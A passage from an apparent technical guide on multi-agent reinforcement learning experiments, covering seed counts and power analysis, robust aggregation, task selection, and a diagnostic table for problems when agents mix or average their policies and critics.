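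Recommendations for larger experiments vary widely. Reveron-Fonseca needed about ten paired seeds to detect a 10-point difference in success rate, but about a hundred when each run recorded only whether the agent had learned the task. *Position* (2024) concludes that intervals based on resampling the observed results need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to be reliable. The right number depends on the measure and the size of the effect, so Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend calculating it with a power analysis like the one above. A pilot with five runs gives only a rough estimate of s, and the true value could be almost three times as high, which would require eight times as many runs.

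Gorsane and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean for combining results across tasks. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. But it can also hide the failure that matters when testing mixing. If one run in ten collapses, the interquartile mean may not show it, so the worst run should be reported as well.

The choice of tasks can also change the outcome. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a comparison on 14 StarCraft maps and found that the winner's lead over one rival disappeared when they selected only six of the maps. Experimenters should therefore fix the tasks, the main measure and the number of runs before training starts.

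### From symptoms to causes

When a test shows harm, its pattern suggests where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp drop at every round | Mismatched hidden units, or too large a step | Compare both policies and their average on stored observations | Align the networks or lower ζ |
| Slow decline as local steps increase | Drift between agents | Repeat with fewer local steps | Mix more often |
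| One group of agents loses | Different dynamics, rewards or meanings of actions | Compare Δᵢ between groups | Mix within groups or keep some layers private |
| All agents behave alike and the team does worse | Averaging or copying has removed useful roles | Compare the agents' actions on the same observations | Add the role to the input or mix only within roles |
| Critic error jumps after mixing | The critic still fits the old policy | Compare predicted and measured returns | Hold the policy fixed while the critic learns |
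| Acceptance rate near 0% | Incompatible networks, a biased critic, or nothing left to learn from neighbours | Run some rejected policies | Align the networks or retrain the critic; if policies already match, mix less often |
| Acceptance rate near 100% | Too lenient a test, or an agent far behind its neighbours | Run some accepted policies | If they bring no gain, require an estimate above twice its standard error |

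Similar behaviour among agents is a problem only if the team needs them to act differently. On a task where every agent should do the same thing, similar behaviour may just mean that they have all learned to do it.

Agents that average critics can compare the critics' predictions on the same states, as *FAuNO* (2025) does with about 500 states. This measures how closely the critics agree, not how accurate they are, because they may all make the same mistake. Small errors matter most for agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value. If two actions have values of 10.0 and 9.9, an error of 0.2 can reverse the choice. *PPS-QMIX* (2024) warns that small parameter differences between value networks can make action choices unstable.

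Pure noise would produce an acceptance rate of about half, so a rate between the extremes does not prove that the test works. Researchers can check the test by mixing a sample of accepted and rejected policies into one agent with the same small weight, keeping the other agents frozen, and measuring the change in return. If the test works, the accepted policies should bring clearly larger gains than the rejected ones.
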